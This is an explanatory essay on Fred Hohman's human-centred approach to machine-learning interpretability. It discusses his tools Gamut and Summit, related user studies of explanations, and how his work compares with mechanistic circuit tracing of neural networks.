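# Fred Hohman's human-centred view of machine learning interpretability

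## Hohman's argument that interpretability depends on people

Fred Hohman is a researcher in human-computer interaction and machine learning who builds interactive tools for understanding machine learning models. He came to the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2015 with degrees in mathematics and physics but, according to Georgia Tech's *Alumnus Building Legacy through Dissertation; Mentorship* (2022), without basic skills such as coding. Polo Chau and Alex Endert supervised his doctorate. He interned at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Microsoft Research and Apple. SIGCHI (2022), the Association for Computing Machinery's group for human-computer interaction, gave his dissertation, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability* (2020), one of that year's three Outstanding Dissertation Awards. According to his curriculum vitae,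 he has held his present post at Apple since January 2021.

In machine learning, an algorithm uses examples to work out the rules that a programmer would otherwise write. The resulting model may contain millions of numbers that nobody chose, and often neither the people who build it nor the people it affects know what it has learned. Hohman's dissertation addresses this difficulty and cites problems that audits found, including gender bias in facial analysis systems and racial bias in predictions of who will reoffend.

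Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. An explanation is a statement, chart or graph about a model or one of its predictions, and it may be accurate or misleading. A local explanation covers one prediction. For a model that estimates house prices, it might list how much a house's size and condition added to the estimate. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, for example with a curve that shows how estimates rise with floor area.

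Two other approaches differ from Hohman's in emphasis. Algorithmic interpretability computes an explanation by a fixed method, and the output is the same whoever reads it. A typical output is a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal features (patterns a neural network has learned to detect) and computations that produce the network's behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field more strictly, requiring an explanation to concern the network itself rather than the product around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causes step by step to the output, and be open to refutation.

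### What there is to understand

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. In *Gamut*, a conference talk about a tool for data scientists, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) sorted the definitions then in use. All of them refer to human understanding of a system, but they differ on what the person is supposed to understand: its internals, such as its components; its operations, meaning the mathematics; its mapping from inputs to outputs; or its representation in an explanation.

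These different definitions can change whether a model counts as interpretable. For example, a formula might estimate a house's price by multiplying a thousand facts about it by a thousand weights and adding up the results. Anyone who knows arithmetic can follow each operation and still have no idea which houses the formula will overprice. The formula is interpretable if the definition concerns its operations, but hardly interpretable if it concerns the mapping from facts to prices. Definitions that focus on the representation carry a particular risk, because a person may fully understand an explanation that is wrong about the model.

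In *Understanding How Data Scientists Understand Machine Learning Models*, a Georgia Tech news item from April 2019, Hohman describes the aim as operationalising interpretability, which means breaking it down into techniques that data scientists can use today, given that organisations already use models despite their problems. He did not try to settle what interpretability is. This is a sensible choice for someone who builds tools, and it means that most of what he says about interpretability concerns what helps people and only indirectly addresses its definition.

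### The argument of the dissertation

In his opening chapter Hohman writes that applying machine learning "is a people problem", and argues that interpretability should be no different. He does not set out his reasoning in formal steps. Put in order, the material of the first two chapters comes to this:

1. People make the decisions at every stage of machine learning. They gather and label data, build and deploy models, and act on the results.
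2. Different people need different things from an explanation.
3. An explanation is an object, such as a chart. An interpretation is what a person builds, often from several explanations.
4. Therefore, designers of interpretability tools must start from knowledge of the users and their tasks.

People make the decisions at every stage of machine learning, but that alone does little to show that interpretability depends on them. People also make the decisions at every stage of building a bridge, and the load it can carry does not depend on who asks. The observation does show that there are many occasions to use an understanding of a model. One person may be looking for mislabelled data, and another may be deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

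Some evidence suggests that people need different kinds of explanation. Hohman cites work suggesting that model builders may prefer global explanations and model users local ones, and his study of data scientists found that they tailor explanations to their audience. *Sensible AI* (2022), which reviews research on the users of explanations, reports that completeness (how much of the system an explanation covers) helps end users form an accurate picture of a system more than soundness (how truthful each part is) does. It also reports that end users find transparent models easier to understand when they have fewer features. These two findings favour different designs, because covering more of a system usually means showing more features. A designer therefore needs to know what task an explanation is for, as well as that its audience is "end users".

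The argument depends mostly on the distinction between an explanation and an interpretation. Hohman adopts an earlier definition of an explanation as a collection of features, from a domain people can understand, that relates one data instance to the model's output. Read literally, this covers only local explanations, although he speaks of global ones too. He adds that an explanation can be truthful or deceptive, which is why people often need several. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes the explanations a system supplies from the interpretation an agent forms by examining them. If this is right, producing a correct heatmap is only part of making a model interpretable. A radiologist and an engineer could draw incompatible conclusions from the same heatmap of a brain scan, and the heatmap alone would not reveal which of them had misread it.

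The conclusion is advice about design, and the dissertation's thesis statement is similarly modest. In it, Hohman claims that a human-centred approach helps researchers and practitioners build interpretability into interactive systems, scale it to large neural networks and communicate it. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that a model's interpretability depends only on the model.

### Whether interpretability is relative to the user

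Tomsett and colleagues reject that view. They argue that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and they define interpretability as the degree to which an agent gains, and can use, the information the system provides. They describe six roles an agent may have: creating the system, operating it, making decisions with its help, being the subject of a decision, having supplied personal data for training, and examining the system as an auditor would. In their loan example, the applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may prefer that she not find out, since she could use the knowledge to game the system.

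Reading Hohman as a relativist about interpretability is an inference from his remarks and the systems he has built, since he has not stated that position explicitly. He reports the view that the right level of sophistication and completeness depends on the audience, and he says that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept".

A change of audience does not change what is true of the model. In the housing example that Hohman, Head and colleagues use, a quality rating of 8 adds $22,295 to the predicted price of one house, and that figure is the same for a data scientist and for a buyer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general version of the point for neural networks, with a definition of faithfulness that does not refer to a reader. An explanation *E* is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values *s*ᵢ it predicts at each layer *i* closely match the activations *x*ᵢ that the model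 actually produces there, for inputs from some set of data *D*.

Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation is "interpreter-relative", because readers have different concepts, prior beliefs and goals. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can work with a coarse account of it, whereas someone who must guarantee the behaviour of a critical system needs a much finer one. They also regard the measure of precision as a choice. Human purposes therefore enter the definition of faithfulness, because somebody has to choose the data *D* and decide how close the match must be. Once those choices are made, the reader's preferences no longer affect whether the explanation is faithful.

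Whether an explanation is true depends on the model, but whether it is worth showing depends on the reader. If interpretability means the degree to which people can understand a model, it is a relation between the two. Similarly, whether someone can read a handwritten letter depends on the handwriting and on that person's eyesight and language, but it is still a matter of fact. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines such a relation more exactly, with three conditions for a user of limited capacity. First, each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. Second, fixing the concepts must fix the model's output. Third, the model must combine concepts only in ways that the user can reason through. Nobody can check the first or third condition without specifying a user. The second is a property of the model, once someone has chosen the concepts.

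Hohman's design advice requires only this weaker kind of relativity. The stronger kind, on which an explanation is good if its user is satisfied, would be hard to defend. Hohman mentions a fraud-detection team whose experts were eager to trust any explanation, unaware that the explanations disagreed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly warns that judging explanations by their practical usefulness, without discipline, becomes an excuse for vagueness, and researchers claim success on easy proxies.

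An explanation can also be useful when it contradicts what the user already believes, depending on the user's purpose. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) separates a user's ability to comprehend a model from the model's agreement with existing knowledge and from its fitness for a purpose, and treats agreement as a prerequisite for fitness. That seems right for a doctor who has to act on a model's advice, but wrong for a developer looking for faults, who learns most from an explanation that exposes something no expert would accept. For example, Hohman's later system Summit revealed that an image classifier relied partly on human hands to recognise a species of fish.

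### Developers, model users and the public

If what to show depends on the reader, designers need some account of who the readers are. Before the dissertation, Hohman had worked on one in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visual tools for deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The survey organises the field by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. In its example, developers (who) want to interpret what a network has learned (why), so they plot its activations (what) as a two-dimensional map (how) after training (when), for a problem in urban planning (where). Changing the "who" is likely to change several of the other answers.

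The survey divides users into three overlapping groups, according to how much they know about deep learning. Model developers build and deploy networks for a living. Their tools expose many settings and are often most useful during training. TensorBoard, Google's visualisation platform, for example, plots a network's performance while it learns. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks, and commonly adapt a model someone else has trained. ActiVis, which Facebook deployed for its engineers and data scientists, lets them compare how a network responds to single examples and to groups of examples. Non-experts typically have no prior knowledge of deep learning. One tool for them is Teachable Machine, a web page where a visitor holds three objects up to a webcam, trains a classifier on them, and watches a bar chart change as one object replaces another.

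Hohman and colleagues also found that most of the work from the AI research communities did not include user studies to check whether people understood the explanations. Some methods produced images that were visually interesting but that viewers could not fully understand. These findings support the dissertation's case better than the general observation that people are involved in machine learning, because they identify something specific that researchers were failing to check.

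However, expertise only partly indicates what people need. The survey's classification puts a rejected loan applicant in the same group as a pupil playing with a webcam if neither knows anything about neural networks. Tomsett and colleagues would separate them, because they define roles by a person's relation to the decision. An applicant who is a machine learning engineer can read a more technical explanation than most, but she still wants to know about her own application. A designer applying Hohman's conclusion would have to ask about both people's expertise and their relation to the decision.

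The last part of the dissertation covers interactive articles for the general public, which are web pages that combine text with animations, charts and simulations that readers can operate. Hohman and Matthew Conlen launched the Parametric Press, an online magazine for such articles. Its first issue, in 2019, included *The Myth of the Impartial Machine*, by Hohman, Conlen and three others, which shows how bias in data collection carries over into a model. *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, published in the journal *Distill* in 2020, connects the practice to research on education and visualisation. In it, Hohman, Conlen, Jeffrey Heer and Chau discuss five things the format can do: connect people with data, make systems playful, prompt readers to reflect, personalise the reading, and reduce the mental effort it takes.

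In one simple technique, readers draw their guess at a trend before the real data appear, which makes them confront what they believed. In another, a slider reveals the statement of a theorem in increasing detail. The slider applies the dissertation's idea about audiences within a single page, since readers with different backgrounds can each stop at the level they can use.

Hohman reports that more than 250,000 people have read the articles. That is a large audience for technical material, but a count of readers is not evidence of what they understood. The articles also mostly explain how machine learning works in general, so the dissertation presents them under the heading of machine learning literacy. A loan applicant who reads *The Myth of the Impartial Machine* may learn how a skewed sample produces an unfair model, but she will not learn why the lender's model turned her down.

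## Does interaction help people understand a model?

Hohman argues in his dissertation that people come to understand a model by interacting with it. The most direct evidence among his studies comes from Gamut, a tool he built with Andrew Head and three researchers at Microsoft. Gamut is a technology probe, a working system that researchers give people to see how they go about a task. Here the task was making sense of a trained model, which was not yet standard practice among data scientists in 2019.

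### Six questions instead of a definition

Hohman, Head and colleagues asked what a person should be able to find out from a model, rather than choosing among the competing definitions of interpretability. They turned the answers into six capabilities that an interface should have, based on a literature review and interviews with four senior machine learning researchers and five practitioners, recruited for their expertise and their interest in interpretability. They illustrated the capabilities with a model that predicts house prices.

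| Capability | What a user might ask |
|---|---|
| Local explanation | Which facts about this house led to a predicted price of $250,000? |
| Comparison | What sets five neighbouring houses, and their prices, apart? |
| Counterfactual | What would one more bedroom do to the price? What would bring it up to $300,000? |
| Nearest neighbours | Which houses in the data most resemble this one? |
| Regions of error | The model learned mostly from older houses worth $100,000 to $300,000. Is its figure of $400,000 for a new house trustworthy? |
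| Feature importance | Which facts matter most to the predictions overall, and is that plausible? |

A list like this is easier to apply than a definition, because people who disagree about what interpretability means can still agree on whether a tool shows how an extra bedroom would change the price.

However, the list depends on who was interviewed. All nine interviewees were machine learning professionals, and Hohman, Head and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the list is complete. A rejected loan applicant who asks how to get approved is asking the same kind of question as the one about reaching $300,000, but she would also want to know which of the changes she could make, and the list does not include that question.

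### A model that people can read one curve at a time

For the probe, the team wanted a model accurate enough for real use and simple enough for a person to see as a whole. They chose the generalized additive model, or GAM. For a house with *m* input features, a GAM predicts the price *y* as

*y* = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *b*₀ is the average prediction for the dataset, each *x* is one input feature, such as floor area, and each *f* is a curve that the model learns from the data. In ordinary linear regression every *f* is a straight line, so an extra square metre adds the same amount to the prediction for a small house as for a large one. A GAM's curves can bend, so an extra square metre may add a lot to the prediction for a small house and very little for a large one.

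People can read each curve alone because each term contains only one input feature. In the housing model, a quality rating of 9 adds about $50,000 to the predicted price whether the house has one bathroom or four. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out that the graphs of a GAM describe exactly how it computes a prediction. Anyone who reads the right value off every graph and adds the values up gets the prediction. The charts that data scientists use for more complex models generally don't describe the computation exactly. A partial dependence chart, for example, varies one input feature and averages over the others, so it is a summary of the model.

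A GAM is a good choice for studying how people read explanations because its charts are exact and readable. If a data scientist misunderstands a GAM, the mistake does not come from a chart that misdescribes the model. Neural networks have no such charts, so results from Gamut do not transfer easily to them.

The simplicity that makes a plain GAM readable also prevents it from representing interactions between input features. A third bathroom may be worth a good deal in a family house and almost nothing in a one-bedroom flat, but the model has to give it the same value in both. An extension called GA²M adds terms for pairs of input features, but each of these terms is a surface rather than a line, which makes it harder to display and read.

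*NODE-GAM* (2021) adds a warning that the curves show association, not causation. A homeowner who sees that a rating of 9 adds $50,000 can conclude that the model would predict a higher price if she entered that rating, but not that a renovation would add $50,000 to what buyers will pay. Gamut's counterfactuals therefore describe the model, although they are easy to mistake for advice about the house.

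### Two houses with nearly the same price

Gamut has three linked views. The first shows the curves, with a histogram under each showing where data are scarce. The second is a waterfall chart for a single house, in which each feature's contribution raises or lowers the running total until it reaches the predicted price. The third is a table of the raw data, which the user can sort and filter. Selecting a house in the table places a dot on every curve, and moving the pointer along a curve shows what the model would predict if that one value changed.

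In the example from Hohman, Head and colleagues, the model predicts a price of $190,606 for one house and $188,620 for another, a difference of only $1,986. The first house has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295 to its predicted price. The second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality alone would make the first house's predicted price $36,635 higher, so the other features must together offset $34,649 of that difference.

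Someone who looked only at the predictions would think the two houses were nearly equivalent, but the model reached similar prices for quite different reasons. Two printed waterfall charts would show this equally well, but interaction lets the user choose which two houses to compare. One of the study's models covers 1,119 houses in Ames, Iowa, which make 625,521 possible pairs, too many to print in advance. This is a good argument for interaction when the user does not know beforehand which comparison will matter. It is weaker for a small set of curves that a person could look through in a few minutes.

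### What twelve data scientists did with Gamut

Hohman, Head and colleagues invited 200 randomly chosen data scientists at a large technology company, received 33 replies and selected 12 participants, half of whom had only one year of experience with machine learning. Each session lasted 90 minutes and began with a tutorial on a model of diamond prices. Participants then explored two more models while thinking aloud. One predicted a quantity, such as the price of a house, and the other a category, such as whether a patient had heart disease. For each model, they spent five minutes writing down hypotheses, then opened the tool and worked through about ten prepared questions.

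All 12 participants answered both the prepared questions and their own. Novices tended to use local explanations, more experienced participants used global ones more often, and the most expert moved freely between the two. One participant noticed from a waterfall chart that the many minor input features sometimes contributed considerably to a prediction, which cast doubt on the common practice of looking only at the top few. In that case, a local explanation corrected a belief about the model as a whole. These observations support Hohman's view that one kind of explanation will not suit everyone, though 12 people are too few to establish how strongly preference depends on expertise.

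The participants also relied heavily on interaction. When asked, they could not think of a way to answer their questions without it, even though the best existing practice for GAMs was to go through static printouts of the curves. They often tried counterfactuals to answer questions and to check how sensitive a prediction was. They sorted by nearest neighbours only a couple of times each, so the six capabilities were not equally useful in practice.

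However, participants were eager to rationalise the explanations without first questioning whether they were correct. They also used the model to confirm what they already believed about the data, and trusted it more as it did so. A GAM's charts show exactly what the model computes, so this habit could mislead participants about whether the model was any good, but not about what it computed. With less exact explanations, it could mislead them about both.

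The study had no comparison group, such as people given the same curves on paper, so it does not show that interaction was the reason everyone answered the questions. The researchers also wrote the prepared questions to exercise Gamut's capabilities, which makes success with Gamut less surprising. Participants could not imagine doing without interaction. This is evidence that they liked it and had come to depend on it during the session, but it does not measure how much more they understood. The study was a probe, meant to find out how people work, so these limits are fair, though they leave the benefit of interaction untested.

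Some participants had at first mistaken a chart of one prediction for a chart of the whole model, which suggests that charts alone may not be enough. In *TeleGam*, Hohman, Srinivasan and Drucker (2019) combined a GAM's charts with automatically generated sentences that the user can adjust. They offered it as a prototype for future user studies, so it does not show whether this combination helps people understand a model.

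### Data scientists who trust charts they cannot read

A later study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), examined whether data scientists notice faults when using interpretability tools. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a trained model and one of two tools. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a more complex model's prediction among its input features. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and the researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, which produced a sharp spike in the predictions at that age.

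On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the 11 noticed the one about age, and one participant using the GAM saw the spike in the curve and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and randomly assigned each to a GAM or SHAP. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the names of the input features rearranged so that the least important appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but few people voiced suspicions, and the rearrangement did not significantly change how ready they judged the model to be for deployment. About two thirds of all respondents rated its readiness highly. Only 5.6%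 could accurately say what the score on the charts meant for explanations of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the curves of individual input features.

This evidence is mixed for Hohman's position. It supports his choice of model, because people read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort. It also supports his emphasis on expertise, because people with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. The evidence also confirms the readiness to rationalise that the Gamut team had observed in a smaller sample.

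The later study of data scientists weakens the inference from fluent use to understanding. Participants in the Gamut sessions used the charts with ease, and Hohman, Head and colleagues judged that by the end everyone understood how the views fitted together. The data scientists were also at ease with their charts, yet most of them missed most of the problems. Gamut's housing curves do have the advantage of being in dollars, while the income model's are in an abstract score. But the Gamut study contained no planted faults, so it could not have shown whether its participants would miss them too.

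Kaur and colleagues recommend interactive tools that let users question an explanation and follow up on it, and they cite Gamut in support. They did not test that recommendation, because participants in their survey saw output that others had generated earlier. The study is also not wholly independent of Gamut, because Rich Caruana of Microsoft co-wrote both papers.

### Whether seeing the model improves decisions

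If people fail to question an explanation, showing them how a model works could make their decisions worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. Some saw the model's weights and others saw a black box. In the first three experiments, the model also used either two input features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

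Each participant in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better in one sense. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's predictions.

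The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1,050,000 in total, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the weights were best placed to spot why, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than participants with the black box did. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

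The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw any model. In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and the effect returned, except among those who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information, so they did not notice that the apartment was unusual.

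These results are evidence against the assumption that seeing how a model works helps people decide when to trust it. They support Hohman's broader point that designers have to find out how explanations affect people, since the results were the opposite of what intuition suggested. They are only indirect evidence about interaction, because nobody in the experiments could manipulate the model, and the participants were not data scientists.

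However, two of the remedies the researchers propose are forms of interaction. One is to hide a model's internals until the user asks for them. The other is to ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model's prediction, much as some interactive articles have readers draw their guess before the real data appear. The third experiment is consistent with the second remedy, but it differed from the earlier experiments in several ways, so it does not isolate the remedy's benefit. If these proposals are right, the useful part of interaction is control over what people see and when, and a screen full of linked charts could do harm.

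### Interactive tutorials and static ones

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) compared interactive and static material. They used four interactive tutorials from Google on fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, and language models. In the one on datasets, readers change how the data define a category and watch the classifications change. The researchers assigned about 200 people to the interactive versions, 201 to PDFs with the same explanations but no interactive parts, and 204 to no tutorial. Before and after, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about a realistic case, one on what had gone wrong and one on how to fix it.

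The abstract reports that interactive simulations effectively improve people's knowledge of AI. People who used them did improve significantly on three of the four topics, but so did many of those who read the PDFs, and which format came out ahead depended on the topic and the question:

| Topic and question | Interactive, before and after | PDF, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: choose a solution | 65% → 86% | 62% → 74% |
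| Datasets: identify the problem | 46% → 65% | 37% → 70% |

On language models, scores fell somewhat in all three groups.

The fairest test compares the groups' final scores after adjusting for what people knew at the start. On that test, the PDF group scored about one percentage point lower than the interactive group (*p* = 0.642), and the group with no tutorial scored about four points lower (*p* = 0.127). Neither difference is statistically significant. On questions about topics they had not studied, the interactive group did significantly better than people with no tutorial (*p* = 0.001), but not significantly better than the PDF readers (*p* = 0.19).

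The margin of error includes anything from an interactive advantage of roughly seven points to a disadvantage of about five, so this result does not show that the formats are equally good. The test could not clearly distinguish a tutorial from no tutorial, so it was also unlikely to detect a modest difference between two tutorials. The result does make a large advantage for interaction unlikely, at least for short lessons and immediate tests. Zhao and colleagues also found that the amount people clicked and scrolled was mostly a poor guide to how much they learned.

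Other comparisons have favoured interaction. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes two, both about teaching how language models work. Users of Transformer Explainer, which Hohman's former supervisor Polo Chau co-authored, answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had blog posts or videos. Users of TransforLearn did better on most questions than readers of a blog tutorial. But a blog post differs from an interactive tool in content as well as format, so these results isolate the effect of interaction less well than a comparison with a PDF of the same lesson.

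All three comparisons concern people learning how a kind of system works in general, so they are more relevant to Hohman's interactive articles than to Gamut. A data scientist examining one particular model has a different task. To test whether interaction helps with that task, researchers could plant errors like the spike at age 38 in a GAM, give half of a group Gamut and the other half printed curves from the same model, and count how many errors each half finds.

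## Understanding a network's mechanisms and understanding by a person

Gamut depended on a model whose parts people could read as curves, and neural networks have no such parts. Even after interviewing every user of a network, a designer still needs something true about how it works to show them, and mechanistic interpretability mainly tries to find this.

### The case for starting with the network

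How a network computes does not depend on who is looking at it, and its method is often one that nobody would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might add the numbers and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. An interface built around users' questions would probably not have included a question about waves.

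Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches to interpretability. Concept-based interpretability begins with a list of concepts and looks for parts of the network that match them. Reverse engineering divides the network into parts, proposes what each part does and tests the proposals, so it can also find things that nobody listed in advance.

Researchers can test such proposals by changing the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the sum, while others work out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Later features combine these results into 95. If that account is right, suppressing the features for the 6 should make the last digit wrong but leave the tens digit unchanged. When the researchers did this, the model confidently answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of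 9 + 9, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because suppressing the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that would match 6 + 6. The experiment could have refuted their account, and its result did not depend on any reader's expertise or preferences.

Another argument concerns safety. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour and to predict how they will behave in untested situations. Users can't list such behaviour in an interview. Gamut's six capabilities, for instance, cover only questions somebody already had.

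This is a good objection to any method whose agenda comes only from users. But researchers who study mechanisms also need some idea of where to look. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude has "can't answer" features and that features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model makes something up can therefore require explaining why a feature was inactive, but their graphs show only active features by default. They found the inactive ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and somebody had to think of making that comparison.

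### How Summit looks inside an image classifier

Hohman has also studied the internal mechanisms of neural networks. His main evidence that a human-centred approach can scale to large networks is Summit, an interactive system he built with Haekyu Park, Caleb Robinson and Polo Chau.

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, applied the system to InceptionV1, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, using the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet dataset. They treat the network as nine main layers, each containing many channels. A channel detects one pattern, such as an edge or a dog's ear, and produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly the pattern appears at each position in the image. Summit turns these grids into a graph for each class in five steps:

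1. For each image, it takes the maximum value on each channel's grid. An average would understate a pattern that appears strongly in only one place.
2. In each layer, it ranks the channels by their maximums and keeps the strongest ones, up to about 3% of the layer's total activation. It then counts how many images of the class kept each channel.
3. It measures how much each channel influences the channels in the next layer. The network computes channel *j* as a sum, *Y*ⱼ = *X*₁ ∗ *K*₁ⱼ + *X*₂ ∗ *K*₂ⱼ + …, where each *X* is a channel in the previous layer and each *K* is a slice of the kernel, a small grid of learned weights that the network slides across that channel (the operation ∗, called convolution). Summit takes the maximum of each term as that channel's influence and records the five most influential channels.
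4. It joins the counts into a graph. The channels are the nodes, and the weight of an edge is the number of images in which one channel was among the five strongest influences on the other.
5. It selects the important nodes with Personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm for ranking web pages. A channel scores highly if it has strong links to other high-scoring channels, and the algorithm also favours channels with high counts from step 2. Summit keeps the top channels in each layer, up to 7.5% of the layer's total score.

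The interface shows each channel as a synthetic image that strongly activates it. Hovering over a channel shows ten real image patches that also strongly activate it, and a slider hides the less important channels.

The best-known result concerns the tench, a fish. Its graph has many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but fish and scale detectors appear only from the sixth of the nine layers. A feature that the researchers call "hands holding fish" draws on "scales", "person" and "fish" features. They checked the training images and found that most showed a person holding the fish. They then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines. Its graph has no people detectors but has detectors for textures such as stripes and quills.

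While exploring a graph, the researchers noticed that the classifier used hands, which nobody had asked about. An interface made for people can therefore also reveal behaviour that users did not think to look for.

Hohman and colleagues write that the tench prediction depends on the "hands holding fish" feature. The graph is good evidence that hand detectors respond to tench photographs and feed into later features, since the influences in step 3 are terms in the network's arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the prediction depends on the feature, because the graph stops at the ninth layer and the researchers did not switch the feature off to see whether the network still recognised a tench. But their conclusion is probably right. Sharkey and colleagues cite separate 2019 work by Brendel and Bethge for the finding that image models identify fish by the fingers holding them.

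Hohman and colleagues also used human judgement to exclude five channels, recomputing every graph without them. These channels responded strongly to something irrelevant, such as the picture's frame, whatever the image. Excluding them makes sense if the goal is to explain what distinguishes a tench, because a channel that responds to every image doesn't help tell a tench from anything else. But those channels are as much a part of the network as the hand detectors, and the graphs leave them out because people found no useful meaning in them.

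The paper reports no user study, a gap that Hohman's own survey had found in AI research a year earlier. Hohman and colleagues showed Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned long-term studies of its use. The paper describes what the four researchers who built Summit learned from using it.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Hohman and colleagues called their graphs attribution graphs, and so did Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic six years later. The shared name doesn't show that one method descends from the other, and the Anthropic team credits the core logic of its graphs to Jacob Dunefsky and his co-authors. The two projects do share some background. Summit's design drew on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which argued that work on neural networks has to combine deep abstractions with rich interfaces. Summit also cites *Activation Atlas*,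 which Shan Carter and Chris Olah worked on before co-writing *Circuit Tracing*.

Anthropic's researchers trained an auxiliary network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model. They used its features as nodes instead of the model's own neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as many features with few active at once, but a transcoder predicts a component's output from its input. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

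Putting the transcoder in place of the components it imitates gives a replacement model. For a given prompt, the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of its connection to *t* on that prompt. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input, much as the bars of Gamut's waterfall chart add up to a predicted price.

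| | Hohman and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What one graph covers | All the images of one class | One output for one prompt |
| Nodes | The network's own channels | Learned features, input tokens, possible outputs and errors |
| Edges | Number of images in which one channel strongly influenced another | Amount that one node adds to another's input |
| Check | Comparison with training images and other classes | Changing features in the original model |

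Anthropic's method needs the check because the replacement model might reach the same answer by a different route. With the largest transcoder for a smaller research model, the replacement model produced the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. To close this gap for a particular prompt, the researchers add back what the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which are unexplained. When the model refused a disguised request for malicious code, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

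The intervention results are encouraging but coarse. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. When the researchers changed something in both models, the responses were similar one layer later and then diverged. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that their set-up nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, so only the indirect effects are a real test. To change the output, they often had to push a feature well below zero rather than switch it off. Still, they have tested their claims by intervention, which has not been done for the claim about the tench.

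The two graphs also differ in scope. Anthropic's is a local explanation, since it covers one prompt, whereas Summit's summarises a whole class. One might expect the reverse, since Sharkey and colleagues say their field studies how a model solves a general class of problems. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that circuit research aims at descriptions valid for all inputs and that theirs do not meet this aim. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

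### Whether an unread circuit is understanding

Even a circuit that is correct in every detail does not provide an understanding of a network until someone has made sense of it. The file of numbers that defines a network is already a perfectly faithful account of what it computes. Anyone who has the file can reproduce every output and change any number to test its effect, but can still fail to understand the network. A circuit is an improvement on the file because a person has some chance of following it.

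Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Somebody has to have that ability, because a circuit saved on a disk produces no predictions until someone uses it. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools, for example, it included graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed and invited others to look for interesting circuits in them, so the explanations existed before anyone understood them.

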